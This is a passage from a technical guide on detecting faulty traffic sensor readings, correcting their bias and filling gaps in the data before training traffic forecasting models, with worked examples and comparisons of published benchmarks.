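- non-zero flow or occupancy that stays the same for at least ten minutes
- occupancy above 99% for at least ten minutes
- occupancy above 35%
- more than 25 vehicles in 30 seconds
- zero flow with some occupancy, or more than one vehicle with almost none
- flow out of proportion to occupancy

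The remaining parameter is the correlation between flow and occupancy. A value near 1 suggests that the detector card is set to send a pulse for each vehicle instead of measuring how long the vehicle stays over the detector. This setting leaves the counts intact but distorts speed estimates.

A detector's health level depends mainly on how long a symptom lasts. A detector is tolerable if it gives error codes for more than an hour in total, impaired if it does so for more than half the day, and nonfunctional if it does so for more than 95% of the day. According to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's summary *Improving Traffic Volume Estimates By Monitoring Health of Loop Detectors*, planners use a tolerable detector for counts only where no healthy one is available. Impaired and nonfunctional detectors become targets for maintenance.

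MnDOT says the system does not mistake common disruptions, such as crashes and road works, for detector failures. Kwon compared the parameters with incident logs for Interstates 94 and 694 from 2015 and 2016. Crashes and stalled vehicles had no noticeable effect on the number of zero counts, but road works and hazards increased it.

The software's limits are loose enough that most road works don't cause it to label a detector impaired. Zeros alone lead to that label only if they make up more than 2,870 of the day's 2,880 readings, so an overnight lane closure doesn't change the label. A closure that lasts all day produces the same zeros as a dead detector, so the health parameters cannot distinguish the two.

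The software then compares each station's daily total with the totals upstream and downstream, after allowing for ramps. If two totals differ by less than 5%, it upgrades the detectors involved to healthy. On 30 May 2019, this rule upgraded an Interstate 35E exit-ramp detector that had reported only zeros all day.

That ramp may have been closed, but a dead detector could also have passed the check. If 50,000 vehicles pass the upstream station and 1,000 leave by a ramp whose detector is dead, the downstream station counts 49,000. The totals differ by only 2%, so the rule would label the dead detector healthy. To tell a closure from a fault, an agency needs its road-work schedule or a camera.

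### Detectors at traffic signals

Freeway rules work poorly at signals, where vehicles routinely stop on the detector. A car waiting at a red light can produce 30 seconds of full occupancy and zero flow, which on a freeway would suggest a fault.

*Automated Identification of Traffic Detector Malfunctions* (Smaglik, Riffle and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed for Oregon that uses only data from green lights. It starts with the signal controller's log, which records when each detector switches on and off. For each green interval, the software isolates the period when a queue is discharging steadily and calculates flow and density (the number of vehicles per length of road). It then fits a curve of flow against density and compares the area under it with that under a reference curve. A large percentage difference suggests a fault.

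The method assesses a detector when monitoring begins and again over time, so it can find detectors that still send data but respond badly to vehicles. Standard signal software misses these detectors because it checks only whether and how often data arrive. Smaglik and colleagues also filmed intersections with a drone and compared the vehicles in the videos with the logs, an independent check that the California and Wisconsin evaluations lacked.

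### Missed faults and deleted congestion

A strict threshold finds more faults but also rejects more correct readings from unusual traffic. California and Minnesota chose very different limits for high occupancy. In Chen's test, a loop fails after 1 hour and 40 minutes above 35% occupancy. Chen studied a San Diego traffic jam with a flow of about 1,300 vehicles an hour. At that flow, with an effective length of 6.5 m, 35% occupancy means a speed of 24 km/h. A working loop in a slower queue for two hours would therefore fail, and PeMS would replace its readings for the whole day. The later limit of 70% makes this error less likely because it corresponds to 12 km/h.

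Minnesota classifies a detector as impaired for high occupancy only if the high occupancy lasts for more than 90% of the day. This rule will almost never reject real congestion, but a detector stuck on for eight hours can still be classified as healthy unless it fails a check on another parameter.

Chen argued that the exact thresholds matter little, because most loops are either clearly good or clearly bad. That is a good argument for dead loops, but a working loop could still be flagged as faulty on an unusual day.

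Wisconsin's abrupt-change rule can flag accurate readings when congestion begins. Suppose a crash slows traffic, and successive five-minute speeds are 100, 98, 40 and 32 km/h. The second speed differs from the average of its neighbours by 28 km/h, and the third by 25 km/h. Both differences exceed the rule's limit of 24 km/h, so it flags the last reading before the slowdown and the first one during it. A forecasting model trained without these readings has no example of how this congestion began.

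The same procedure rejects speeds recorded in heavy congestion if they fall outside a range fitted to 95% of the station's own readings. It will therefore reject about one in twenty congested readings even if the detector works perfectly.

Comparisons with neighbours have a similar weakness. Chen also designed a live test that predicts each reading from nearby loops and calculates the probability that it is good:

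probability = 0.95g ÷ (0.95g + 0.05)

In this example, 95% of the loop's readings are normally good. g is the height of a bell curve centred on the prediction, and the test assumes that a faulty loop is equally likely to report any occupancy. Suppose the neighbours predict 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A reading of 12% has a 99.5% probability of being good, but a reading of 25% has less than 0.1%. A queue that has reached this loop but not most of its neighbours would also produce a high reading and a low prediction.

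The test wrongly flagged good readings during congestion. Chen considered this acceptable because PeMS fills the gaps with reasonable estimates, and because removing bad readings might matter more than keeping good ones. This is sensible for monthly traffic totals but riskier for a forecasting model, because the estimates come from neighbouring detectors that the queue has not yet reached. The training data then show the queue arriving late or not at all.

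Deleting unusual readings can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 4 km/h for 276 of a day's 288 five-minute readings and by 40 km/h for the 12 after a crash. Its mean absolute error is 5.5 km/h. If screening removes those 12 readings, the error falls to 4 km/h although the forecasts are the same.

Learned fault detection faces the same trade-off. Its two standard measures are recall, the share of faults it finds, and precision, the share of rejected readings that are really faulty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings are faulty, and a model rejects 90 of them along with 2% of the good ones, or 198 readings. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 31%.

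*MDRC* (2026), which presents a method for reconstructing corrupted sensor data for signal control, tested how a fault detector's recall affects travel time. The test used a simulated network based on Jinan, China, with half the sensor data missing. Average travel time was 485 seconds when the detector found 60% of the missing channels and 386 seconds when it found 80%. These recall rates were settings in the simulation, and precision was fixed at 100%, so the experiment does not measure the effect of rejecting good readings.

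Agencies can limit the damage by flagging suspect readings and keeping the originals. They can mask impossible values, which means marking them as missing so that they don't affect a model or an error score. Before masking merely unusual readings, agencies should compare them with incident logs, road-work schedules or probe data.

A developer can also measure false rejections by running the screening rules on data from days when crashes were recorded and the detectors were known to be working. If the rules reject six of the twelve five-minute readings in the hour after a crash, but only one in a hundred at other times, they are discarding valid readings of congestion.

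## Finding readings that look normal but are wrong

A biased detector can pass every screening check. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour pass a detector that reports 900. A forecasting model trained on its readings learns to predict 900. The model's forecasts match the detector's readings exactly but are 100 vehicles an hour below the actual traffic flow.

The bias shows up when a technician repairs the detector. The reported flow jumps from 900 to 1,000, or 11%, although traffic hasn't changed. The model still predicts 900, so its error score rises from zero to 100 even though the data have improved. Refitting it to a mixture of old and new readings doesn't help much. With equal amounts of each, a least-squares fit predicts 950, which is wrong for both periods. The agency should record the repair date, then either train only on later data or multiply the older readings by 1,000 ÷ 900 = 1.11.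 It can estimate that factor by comparing readings from the weeks before and after the repair, provided that traffic stayed the same.

Developers often overlook readings that look normal but are wrong. In *Networked sensor data error estimation*, Yang, Yang and Fan (2019) reviewed methods that learn traffic patterns to fill gaps in data, and knew of none that allowed for systematic errors in the readings it learned from.

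### Loops that count a vehicle twice

*Diagnosing Chronic Errors in Freeway Loop Detectors from Existing Field Hardware* (Coifman and Lee, 2011) compared loops at 15 stations in Columbus, Ohio, with video of the same traffic, checking 78,785 detections one by one.

At four sites, some loops also detected vehicles in the next lane, an error called splashover. Of the 3,758 detections there, 473 (12.6%) were duplicate records of a vehicle in another lane. These duplicates added 15% to the true count of 3,177 vehicles. The worst loop reported 441 vehicles in ten minutes, when only 164 had used its lane. That is a rate of 2,646 an hour, still below the 3,100 at which Wisconsin's screening procedure rejects a reading.

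A loop can also count one truck twice. It senses metal close to the road, so it may stop detecting a truck while the trailer's high floor passes over it, then detect the truck again at the rear axles. At one station this happened to 306 of 7,243 vehicles, and nearly all of the 306 were trucks with trailers. Double counting of this kind makes flow too high and occupancy too low, whereas splashover makes both too high.

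Coifman and Lee's software finds split trucks by looking for two detections separated by a very short gap, the second lasting less than 72% as long as the first. Further checks adjust the permitted gap for traffic speed and reject pairs that would make a vehicle longer than 100 feet (30 m). The software found 834 of 891 split vehicles. It wrongly marked 0.16% of detections in free-flowing traffic and 0.86% in congestion, where a car close behind another can look like a trailer.

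### Wrong sensitivity and wrong vehicle length

Both errors often come from the sensitivity setting on the detector card. A loop detects vehicles in the next lane if its sensitivity is too high, and if it is too low, the loop loses a truck halfway and records it as more than one vehicle. Ohio's transport department raised the sensitivity of 14 loops at two stations, and they stopped splitting trucks. However, vehicles in the next lane then accounted for 68 of the next 803 detections at one of the loops.

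Sensitivity also affects occupancy, because a more sensitive loop starts detecting each vehicle earlier and stops detecting it later. At one of the two stations, the median time a vehicle registered on the loop rose by more than 20% after the adjustment. Software that estimates speed from a single loop and still assumes the old effective length would then report 83 km/h for traffic moving at 100 km/h.

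Coifman and Lee check the setting with that same median, taken over a whole day. Most vehicles are cars in free-flowing traffic with an effective length of about 20 feet (6.1 m), so at 65 mph (105 km/h) the median should be between 11 and 14 sixtieths of a second. On one day in 2005, 57% of the loops along 14 miles (23 km) of Interstate 71 fell outside the range expected for their speed limit. A single factor corrects the error:

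correction factor = true free-flow speed ÷ free-flow speed estimated from the loop

In the example, the factor is 100 ÷ 83, or about 1.2. The agency multiplies the loop's speeds by 1.2 and divides its occupancies by 1.2. Coifman and Lee used the speed limit as the true speed. This is convenient, but if drivers exceed the limit by 10%, the corrected speeds will be about 9% too low. A radar gun gives a more accurate speed.

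The same factor corrects speeds calculated from a wrong assumed vehicle length, but in that case the agency should not adjust the occupancies, because the loop measured them correctly.

Loop detectors at traffic signals can miscount even when they work as designed. According to *Parallel Closed-Loop Connected Vehicle Simulator for Large-Scale Transportation Network Management* (2018), agencies often wire the loops of adjacent lanes to one output, and a loop at the stop line is 40 to 50 feet (12 to 15 m) long. Several vehicles can therefore register as one. Anyone training a model on signal data should check how the loops are wired before treating their output as vehicle counts.

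### The Caltrans splashover test

Coifman and Lee developed a test for splashover, in which a detector picks up a vehicle in the next lane. A single case looks the same in the data as two vehicles passing side by side, so the test compares how often these overlaps occur with how often they would occur by chance.

1. Choose two adjacent lanes. Call one the source and the other the target, the lane under suspicion.
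2. Count the target detections that begin and end during a source detection. Splashover usually has this pattern because a loop senses a vehicle in the next lane more weakly, and so for less time.
3. Shift the source lane's record by five seconds and count the target detections that begin during a source detection. Any overlap is now a coincidence. This looser rule deliberately overestimates chance overlaps, to avoid false alarms.
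4. Subtract the second count from the first. A positive result indicates splashover.

The worst loop in Columbus had a first count of 240 and a second count of 60. The loop on the other side of the same source lane, which had no splashover, had counts of 7 and 47.

Coifman and Lee ran the test on 94 lane pairs, counting each direction separately. It flagged seven, five of which had splashover. It missed two pairs in which only 1.2% and 3.3% of source detections had splashed over. Both false alarms came from stations just before a lane ended. Often, a vehicle beside them had kept drivers still in that lane from merging, so vehicles crossed the detectors side by side more often than chance would predict. After the Ohio department reduced the sensitivity of two flagged loops, video showed no further splashover at either.

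The test needs free-flowing traffic and the exact start and end times of each detection. Most controllers discard those times after calculating their totals, so an agency that wants to run the test may have to change what it records.

### Cameras and radar

Camera errors depend on light and weather. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of railway-crossing sensors, describes the main causes. Rain and snow make brightness fluctuate and hide the edges of objects. Ice can cover the lens completely, and fog leaves condensation on it. At night, fog also scatters light back into the camera as glare. If these conditions make a camera miss vehicles, a forecasting model that takes weather as an input may learn that rain reduces traffic by more than it really does.

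Accuracy figures often come from tests in easier conditions than a system will face in use. *Data collection from highways* (2026) derives an accuracy of about 86% for a counting method that runs on small roadside computers. The tests used four videos and one field site, all in daylight and with the camera looking almost straight down. The paper warns of substantially worse results at night, in heavy rain and from oblique angles. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared detection from cameras on vehicles in clear weather, in fog, in rain and at night, and found it least stable at night. In one night scene, the software detected a nearby vehicle but missed buses and pedestrians. Fixed roadside cameras may do better or worse than cameras on vehicles, so a buyer should ask for separate error rates for day, night and rain.

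Radar copes better with fog and rain, but vehicles can still block its view. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (Zhu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial roadside radar with drone video for 80 minutes at a highway merge in Fort Worth, Texas. The radar's average speeds were off by less than 4%, but its traffic volumes were off by about 24%, mainly because it missed vehicles. At a typical moment, it detected 65% of the vehicles present in free-flowing traffic and 54% in congestion, when trucks hid cars and many vehicles moved too slowly to stand out.

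This was one radar at one difficult site, but the error is much larger than the 2 to 13.8% in older tests of overhead radar. The undercount was also fairly steady over time, which makes it easier to correct with a single factor but means there is no sudden change to alert an operator.

### Probe data

An average speed based on only a few probes is unreliable. If drivers' speeds have a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the standard error of the average is 5.8 km/h with three probes and 1.8 km/h with 30. Adding probes doesn't remove bias if they come from an unrepresentative mix of people.

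Two studies of phone location data show such bias. *Planning for isolation?* (2026) used data from 357,901 people in Brasilia, yet more than a quarter of populated census tracts had no device in the sample, and higher-income tracts were somewhat over-represented. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) compared data from a group of phone apps with data from Facebook and found that the bias differed by source and by place. Coverage in the app data depended most on factors such as internet access, income and car ownership, whereas population size and age mattered more in the Facebook data. Both studies compare devices with residents, so they don't measure errors in traffic speeds.

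A change of supplier can look like a change in traffic. Suppose a supplier's probes make up 5% of vehicles, and the agency multiplies their number by 20 to estimate volume. If a new supplier covers 6% and the agency keeps the old factor, every estimated volume rises by 20%. The agency should buy both feeds for a few weeks and calculate a new factor for each road, since one factor for the whole network would hide local differences.

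The factors can come from biased loops. If 50 probes pass a loop that correctly counts 1,000 vehicles, the probes' share is 5%, and 50 probes on a road without detectors imply 1,000 vehicles there too. If the loop instead counts only 900, the calculated share rises to 5.6% and the estimate for the other road falls to 900. *Traffic Network Partitioning for Hierarchical Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram Applications* (2020) describes another bias that arises when an analyst combines several loops to estimate the share. A vehicle that passes three loops is counted three times, so the method has to weight the detections.

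Reporting delay causes a third kind of error. Suppose traffic slows from 100 to 40 km/h at eight o'clock and the probe feed shows it five minutes late. The feed is wrong by 60 km/h for those five minutes, so its average error over the hour is only 5 km/h, but the error occurs when operators most need to react. An analyst can measure the delay by shifting the probe series one minute at a time to find where it best matches a nearby detector's series.

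### Counting against video or a second sensor

Synchronised video gives the most direct measurement of bias. Caltrans developed the C1 Reader, which sits in the roadside cabinet and records the time of every detection. The VideoSync software lines up these times with video of the same lanes, so a reviewer can identify false positives (detections without a vehicle) and false negatives (vehicles without a detection). Caltrans used this method in the Bay Area to compare loops with an infrared detector. Its *Next Generation C1 Loop Detector Reader* (2025) describes a cheaper reader.

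Reviewers should count lost vehicles and split vehicles separately because the two errors can cancel out. In Fort Worth, the radar lost many vehicles for most of their journey through the site and sometimes split a truck into several objects. But it recorded 5,430 vehicle tracks and the drone 5,278, a difference of only 3%, so comparing the totals alone would have made the radar look accurate.

The review should also start from the video, because the detector's log omits any vehicle that the loop never registered. Coifman and Lee worked from the log, so they had to look for missed vehicles separately. They did this at a few stations and found that such vehicles were rare.

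A short count gives only a rough estimate of a detector's miss rate. If a detector misses 5% of vehicles at random, a reviewer who watches 200 vehicles could easily find anywhere from 4 to 16 missed, an estimated miss rate of 2% to 8%. With 2,000 vehicles, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

### Using neighbouring stations to estimate bias

An agency can't film the traffic at thousands of detectors, but it can compare their counts. If three stations in a row, with no ramps between them, report 1,000, 900 and 1,000 vehicles over the same long period, the middle one is probably undercounting. Least squares changes all three counts to 967, spreading one detector's error over its working neighbours. *ℓ1-minimization method for link flow correction* (2017) instead minimises the sum of the absolute changes, which here leaves the two matching counts alone and raises the middle one to 1,000.

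The network model of Yang and colleagues extends the comparison to roads with ramps and junctions, and estimates a lasting bias for each detector site. It assumes that

reported count = true count × (1 + bias) + random error

A site that reports 900 of every 1,000 vehicles has a bias of −0.1. Multiplying its counts by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, corrects them on average. The model estimates the multipliers that make the number of vehicles entering each junction equal the number leaving it.

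Suppose an on-ramp joins a freeway. The upstream site is newly calibrated, so the agency trusts it, but the other two may be biased.

| Hour | Upstream (trusted) | Ramp | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 4,000 | 1,200 | 4,500 |
| Midday | 3,000 | 360 | 2,970 |

If r and d are the multipliers for the ramp and the downstream site, then:

4,000 + 1,200r = 4,500d

3,000 + 360r = 2,970d

The solution is r = 0.83 and d = 1.11, so the ramp site overcounts by 20% and the downstream site undercounts by 10%. One hour would not have been enough, because one equation cannot determine two multipliers. A second hour helps only if the ramp's share of traffic is different. Yang and colleagues therefore group readings, for example by time of day, so that this share differs between groups, and average within each group to reduce random error.

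Real networks have many more equations, and random errors prevent an exact solution. The algorithm first estimates the multipliers with all equations weighted equally. It then estimates each site's random error, gives less weight to the noisier equations and recalculates the multipliers, repeating these steps until they settle. A statistical test shows which multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. Finally, the model calculates the most likely true flows that balance at every junction.

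The result depends heavily on the accuracy of the trusted sites. If the upstream site in the example also misses one vehicle in ten, it reports 3,600 and 2,700. The equations then give r = 0.75 and d = 1.00, so the faulty downstream site appears healthy. An agency should therefore verify its trusted sites by video. The model also assumes that each bias stays constant, which is doubtful for a camera that misses more vehicles at night.

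Caltrans' *Improving Transportation Information Resilience* (2020) presents an open-source program that reads PeMS data. The researchers tested it on simulated traffic and on the freeways of northern Orange County. The Orange County test was meant to show that the method works on a large network, but the summary does not compare the results with video counts.

An agency can test such corrections by hiding one detector at a time and predicting its count from the others. *Data-driven regional traffic simulation from heterogeneous mobility sources* (2026) does this but hides all detectors on the same stretch of road together, so that none of them can be used to predict another's count. Because the test compares estimates with detector readings, it can't detect a bias that all the detectors share.

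### Roads and people that sensors miss

Uneven sensor coverage also biases a model's error score, which includes only the places where someone measured traffic. In *FairTP*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) mapped sensors in Hong Kong and found that a standard forecasting network was notably less accurate in areas with few sensors.

Minimising average error can preserve this gap. Suppose 90 detectors in a city centre have an average error of 3 km/h and 10 in the suburbs have an average error of 9 km/h. Reducing the centre's error by 0.5 km/h lowers the overall average by 0.45 km/h, while reducing the suburbs' error by 3 km/h lowers it by only 0.3 km/h, so training favours the centre.

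During training, FairTP penalises differences in percentage error between regions. It also regularly selects a new set of training sensors, favouring those with poor recent forecasts and regions with too few sensors in the set. In tests on two real datasets, Xia and colleagues found that this made accuracy more even with little loss overall. They warn that the penalty alone can close the gap by making forecasts worse in well-covered regions, so an agency should look at each region's error as well as the difference between regions. Reweighting cannot reveal the error on a road that has no sensor.

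Similarly, *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (2026) found that bicycle-sharing demand models designed for accuracy at new stations still had unequal errors across income groups. In one set of new stations in New York, the mean absolute error was 0.717 at two stations in areas with incomes of $36,000 to $59,000, and 0.343 at six stations in areas with incomes of $90,000 to $149,000. Two stations are too few to establish the size of the gap. Including income groups in the training reduced the inequality without much loss of accuracy.

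Sensors can also miss some road users on a road with good sensor coverage. Yang and colleagues list missed motorcycles among the systematic errors of traffic sensors. Caltrans' *Evaluating the Performance of Traffic Detection Devices* (2025) describes using synchronised video to test whether a new detector can tell bicycles from cars and trucks.

When a signal controller minimises average delay, it leaves out the delay of any cyclist the sensors miss. If 40 detected cars wait 20 seconds each and two undetected cyclists wait 120 seconds each, the controller calculates an average of 20 seconds, while the true average is 24.8. Halving the cyclists' wait would not change the calculated average. A reviewer who already counts cars on video can also count cyclists and motorcyclists, and report a separate miss rate for each.

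## Filling gaps and forecasting with incomplete data

Readings can be missing because they never arrived or because screening software rejected them. An agency can replace a missing reading with an estimate (imputation), or mark it as missing and have the model forecast without it. The better choice depends largely on how long the gap lasts and how many neighbouring detectors it affects.

### Patterns of missing data

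*A Survey and Benchmarking of Spatial-Temporal Traffic Data Imputation Models* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) classifies gaps by whether they are scattered or continuous, both in time and across neighbouring detectors. The table adds two harder cases, in which a detector has no recent readings.

| Gap | Typical cause | What an estimate can use |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered readings | A brief network interruption | The same detector's readings minutes before and after |
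| Hours on one detector | Equipment failure | Neighbouring detectors, and the same detector on other days |
| Hours on a group of neighbours | A power failure | More distant detectors, and other days |
| Months on one detector | A broken loop awaiting repair | Old readings, neighbours and probe data |
| A road that never had a detector | Nobody installed one | Neighbours and probe data |

Long gaps are common. *Impact of Data Loss on Multi-Step Forecast of Traffic Flow* (2022) describes five years of data from more than 550 loop sites in Bremen, Germany. Many of the detectors had less than 50% of their data, and some gaps lasted months.

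Researchers use a group of methods known as kriging to estimate traffic on roads without detectors. TREC's *Machine Learning and Big Data-Based Approaches for Quality Freeway Volumes*, a summary of a University of Arizona dissertation, describes using crowdsourced data to estimate volumes where loops are faulty or absent. To test such a method, a developer has to hide a working detector's entire history, because a road without detectors has no readings to compare with the estimates.

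Gaps can also depend on the traffic. Suppose traffic moves at 100 km/h for ten hours and at 40 km/h for two, and a detector loses half its readings during the slow hours. The true average speed is 90 km/h, but the remaining readings average 94.5 km/h. Filling the gaps with that average would make the congestion look milder than it was. In other speed data, the gaps fall mostly outside the slow hours. *Scalable Low-Rank Tensor Learning for Spatiotemporal Traffic Data Imputation* (2020) used one such dataset, with up to 73.09% of values missing, mostly at night.

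Sunesh, Ma and Nilol (2026), in *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data*, used a year of speeds from 147 Seattle detectors to test whether traffic conditions help predict which detectors will send no data in the next five minutes. Predictions from simple features of the readings scored 0.685, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a model's summary of traffic across the network scored 0.784. Traffic conditions therefore carry some information about outages, but this doesn't show that congestion causes them, since maintenance at regular hours could produce the same pattern.

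### Why a method that fills scattered gaps can fail on blocks

Suppose a detector reports 95 km/h at 07:55 and 91 km/h at 09:05, with nothing in between. Linear interpolation draws a straight line across the gap:

estimate = earlier reading + (later reading − earlier reading) × time elapsed ÷ length of gap

At 08:30, 35 of the 70 minutes have passed, so the estimate is 95 − 4 × 35 ÷ 70 = 93 km/h, but traffic has actually slowed to 38 km/h.

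A neighbouring detector kept working. On past days, the best fit between the two was:

speed = 10 + 0.85 × neighbour's speed

The neighbour reported 36 km/h at 08:30, which gives an estimate of 40.6 km/h.

| Time | True speed | Interpolation | Average of past weekdays | Regression on neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | 64 | 94.1 | 70 | 61.0 |
| 08:30 | 38 | 93.0 | 52 | 40.6 |
| 08:50 | 60 | 91.9 | 66 | 57.6 |
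| Mean absolute error | – | 39.0 | 8.7 | 2.7 |

Interpolation has erased the morning peak. The average of past weekdays shows a peak, but a milder one than this morning's.

Suppose instead that only the 08:30 reading is missing, and the detector reports 40 km/h at 08:25 and 39 km/h at 08:35. Interpolation gives 39.5 km/h, an error of 1.5 km/h, compared with 2.6 km/h for the regression. A developer who tests both methods by deleting scattered readings will therefore choose interpolation, and the agency's filled-in data will miss the peak in the first long outage.

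Neural networks can fail on missing blocks for a similar reason. Many of them first look for a pattern in each detector's own readings and then combine the results across detectors. *STAMImputer* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that these networks often do badly when whole blocks are missing. If a detector records nothing throughout the network's input period, there is no pattern to find. *PAST* (2025) likewise argues that relations between nearby readings are enough to fill random gaps, but that longer or wider gaps need additional information.

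The regression can also fail. If the neighbouring detector shares a cabinet with the failed one, it will usually lose power at the same time, and a crash between the two detectors disrupts the usual relation between the speeds they measure.

Interpolation also needs the reading from 09:05, which a live system does not have at 08:30. It can only carry forward the 07:55 reading of 95 km/h, which is even further from the true speed. Published tests often allow readings from both sides of a gap. *Geometry-Aware Operator Families for Structured Representation Learning* (2026), which tests both independent and regional outages, states that its test works this way and does not measure forecasting. A buyer should ask whether a quoted accuracy depends on readings taken after the gap.

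### How the methods work

**Historical average.** The Bremen study fills a gap with the mean for the same weekday and time:

estimate = sum of available readings for that weekday and time ÷ number of those readings

If a detector recorded 50, 54 and 48 km/h at 08:30 on three past Tuesdays and nothing on a fourth, averaging the three readings gives an estimate of 152 ÷ 3 = 50.7 km/h for the missing one. This method works for a gap of any length, but it can't show the effect of a crash that happens during the gap.

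*Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) includes two methods even simpler than interpolation. One copies the last available reading, and the other copies the reading from the same time a day or a week earlier.

**Regression on neighbours.** With several neighbours, the equation in the example has one term for each. A developer fits it to data from days when all the detectors worked. An equation that uses three neighbours gives no result when one of them sends no data, so the software also needs equations for smaller sets of neighbours.

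**Matrix completion.** Imagine a table with one row per detector and one column per time. If detector A counts 100, 200 and 150 vehicles and detector B counts 50, 100 and an unknown number, the obvious guess is 75, because B's row is half of A's. Matrix completion applies the same idea to thousands of rows that share a few patterns:

minimise ‖X‖* while X agrees with every reading that arrived

X is the completed table. ‖X‖*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the table's singular values, and it tends to be small when a few patterns explain the table. This basic version cannot fill in a dead detector. If B reported nothing, any values in its row would fit the data, and minimizing the norm would set them all to zero.

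**Tensor completion** stacks one such table for each day. This third dimension lets the method also use the detector's readings from other days. LATC, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues tested, minimises a version of the norm for the stacked tables and adds a penalty that keeps each estimate consistent with the readings around it in time.

The choice of norm greatly affects accuracy. *MNT-TNN* (2025) compared several such methods on PEMS-BAY, a set of freeway speeds from the San Francisco Bay Area with an average of about 63 mph (101 km/h). It used root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight. With 30% of the values missing, a method called TNN had an error of 1.76 mph (2.8 km/h), and with 90% missing, 4.63 mph (7.5 km/h). An older method, HaLRTC, had errors of 18.30 and 52.56 mph (29.5 and 84.6 km/h), which are too large to be useful here.

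**Graph neural networks.** These treat detectors as points and the roads between them as links. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, set the strength of each link from the distance by road:

link strength = exp(−distance² ÷ σ²)

The link strength is zero beyond a chosen distance. If σ is 2 km, the link to a detector 1 km away has a strength of 0.78, and the link to one 4 km away has a strength of 0.02. Each layer of the network combines a detector's own data with a weighted sum of its neighbours' data, so in a simple design information moves one link per layer. With three layers, no data from working detectors reaches the middle of an outage that covers ten detectors in a row.

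Nobody knows the true values in a real gap, so developers train these networks by hiding readings that did arrive. The network estimates the hidden readings, and the training program scores only those estimates. If developers hide only scattered readings, the network is not trained on blocks of missing readings.

**Diffusion models.** In training, a program adds random noise to the hidden readings in many small steps:

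noisy value = √a × true value + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy values and the readings that arrived. To fill a gap, it starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Running this 100 times gives 100 possible versions of the missing hour, and their spread indicates how uncertain the estimate is. PriSTI, another of the methods that Guo and colleagues tested, first fills the gap by linear interpolation and uses the result as a guide. (The "diffusion" in the 2017 paper's title refers to traffic spreading through the road network and is unrelated.)

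### Where simple methods win

Guo and colleagues tested methods for filling gaps in 20 scenarios that combined four gap patterns with five rates of missing data. The table shows mean absolute errors, in vehicles per five minutes, for PEMS04, a set of California freeway flows from 307 detectors, with half the readings missing at random. It gives separate errors for the quarter of samples with the most variable traffic and the quarter with the steadiest. The times come from the same study.

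| Method | Type | Variable traffic | Steady traffic | Training time | Filling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading | Copying | 34.0 | 11.4 | – | – |
| BRITS | Recurrent network | 25.6 | 10.2 | 42 minutes | 17 seconds |
| LATC | Tensor completion | 27.9 | 9.8 | 14 minutes | – |
| ImputeFormer | Attention network | 24.3 | 7.5 | 4.3 hours | 8 seconds |
| GCASTN | Graph network | 22.8 | 7.3 | 38.5 hours | 107 seconds |
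| PriSTI | Diffusion | 30.8 | 11.2 | 19.1 hours | 2.4 hours |

The diffusion model took longest to fill the gaps and was less accurate than methods that need much less computation. In steady traffic, it was barely more accurate than copying the last reading, and another complex network, E²GAN, was slightly less accurate than copying (11.7). Every method was far less accurate in variable traffic, when operators need the data most.

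No method did best across all datasets and gap patterns. On PEMS04 and a similar California dataset, ImputeFormer did best when the detectors without data were scattered around the network, and LATC did best when whole groups of neighbouring detectors had no data. BRITS, which does not use the road network, did best on hourly speeds from Seattle. IGNNK, a fairly simple graph network, did best in most gap patterns on data from Taiwan, where neighbouring detectors gave similar readings. Accuracy changed little with up to 50% of the data missing, but fell sharply at 70% and 90%.

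Sunesh and colleagues used gaps more like those in a real network. They hid 300 blocks of Seattle data, averaging 14 readings (70 minutes) each, and compared 13 ways to fill them. The table gives root mean square errors in mph.

| Method | All missing readings pooled | Average per outage |
|---|---|---|
| TimesNet (large neural network) | 4.13 | 3.05 |
| State-space model | 4.18 | 3.24 |
| Linear interpolation | 4.97 | 3.21 |
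| Last reading | 7.36 | 3.99 |

Interpolation ranks fourth of 13 methods if each outage counts equally, but eleventh if each missing reading does. Weighting by reading gives long outages more influence and lets a few large errors dominate the score. An agency whose outages are mostly short could reasonably interpolate the short gaps in its archive and use a better method for the long ones.

The state-space model describes the whole network with 20 hidden numbers:

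next hidden numbers = A × present hidden numbers + noise

readings = C × hidden numbers + noise

A and C are tables of fitted values. When one detector sends no data, readings from the others still update the hidden numbers, which the model then uses to estimate the missing reading. The model stores 28,856 values, compared with 37.6 million for TimesNet, and the difference in accuracy between them could be due to chance.

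Sunesh and colleagues also tested forecasts for 30 minutes after each outage ended. The state-space model's error was 4.50 mph (7.2 km/h), compared with 9.08 mph (14.6 km/h) for carrying the last reading forward. The two methods also forecast differently, so the difference in error can't be attributed to better filling alone.

The version in the table uses missing readings as a clue about traffic. This feature reduced the pooled error only slightly, from 4.26 to 4.18, and doubled the training time. In a separate test on Los Angeles data, Sunesh and colleagues simulated outages that depended on traffic, and the feature cut the 30-minute forecast error by 6%, from 5.11 to 4.79 mph (8.2 to 7.7 km/h). The feature is probably worth the extra computation only where an agency has evidence that its outages depend on traffic.

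When very little data is missing, the method used to fill the gaps hardly affects forecast accuracy. *Graph-Partitioning-Based Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network for Large-Scale Traffic Forecasting* (2019) tested three simple methods on data from 180 California detectors with 0.054% missing. The typical forecast error was 1.77 after filling with historical means or interpolation, and 1.78 with historical medians.

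### Filling first or forecasting directly

The alternative to filling the gaps is to mask them. The software gives the model two numbers for each reading: the value, and a mask that is 1 if the reading arrived and 0 if it did not. An empty road is then (0, 1) and a missing reading is (0, 0). The error score uses the same mask:

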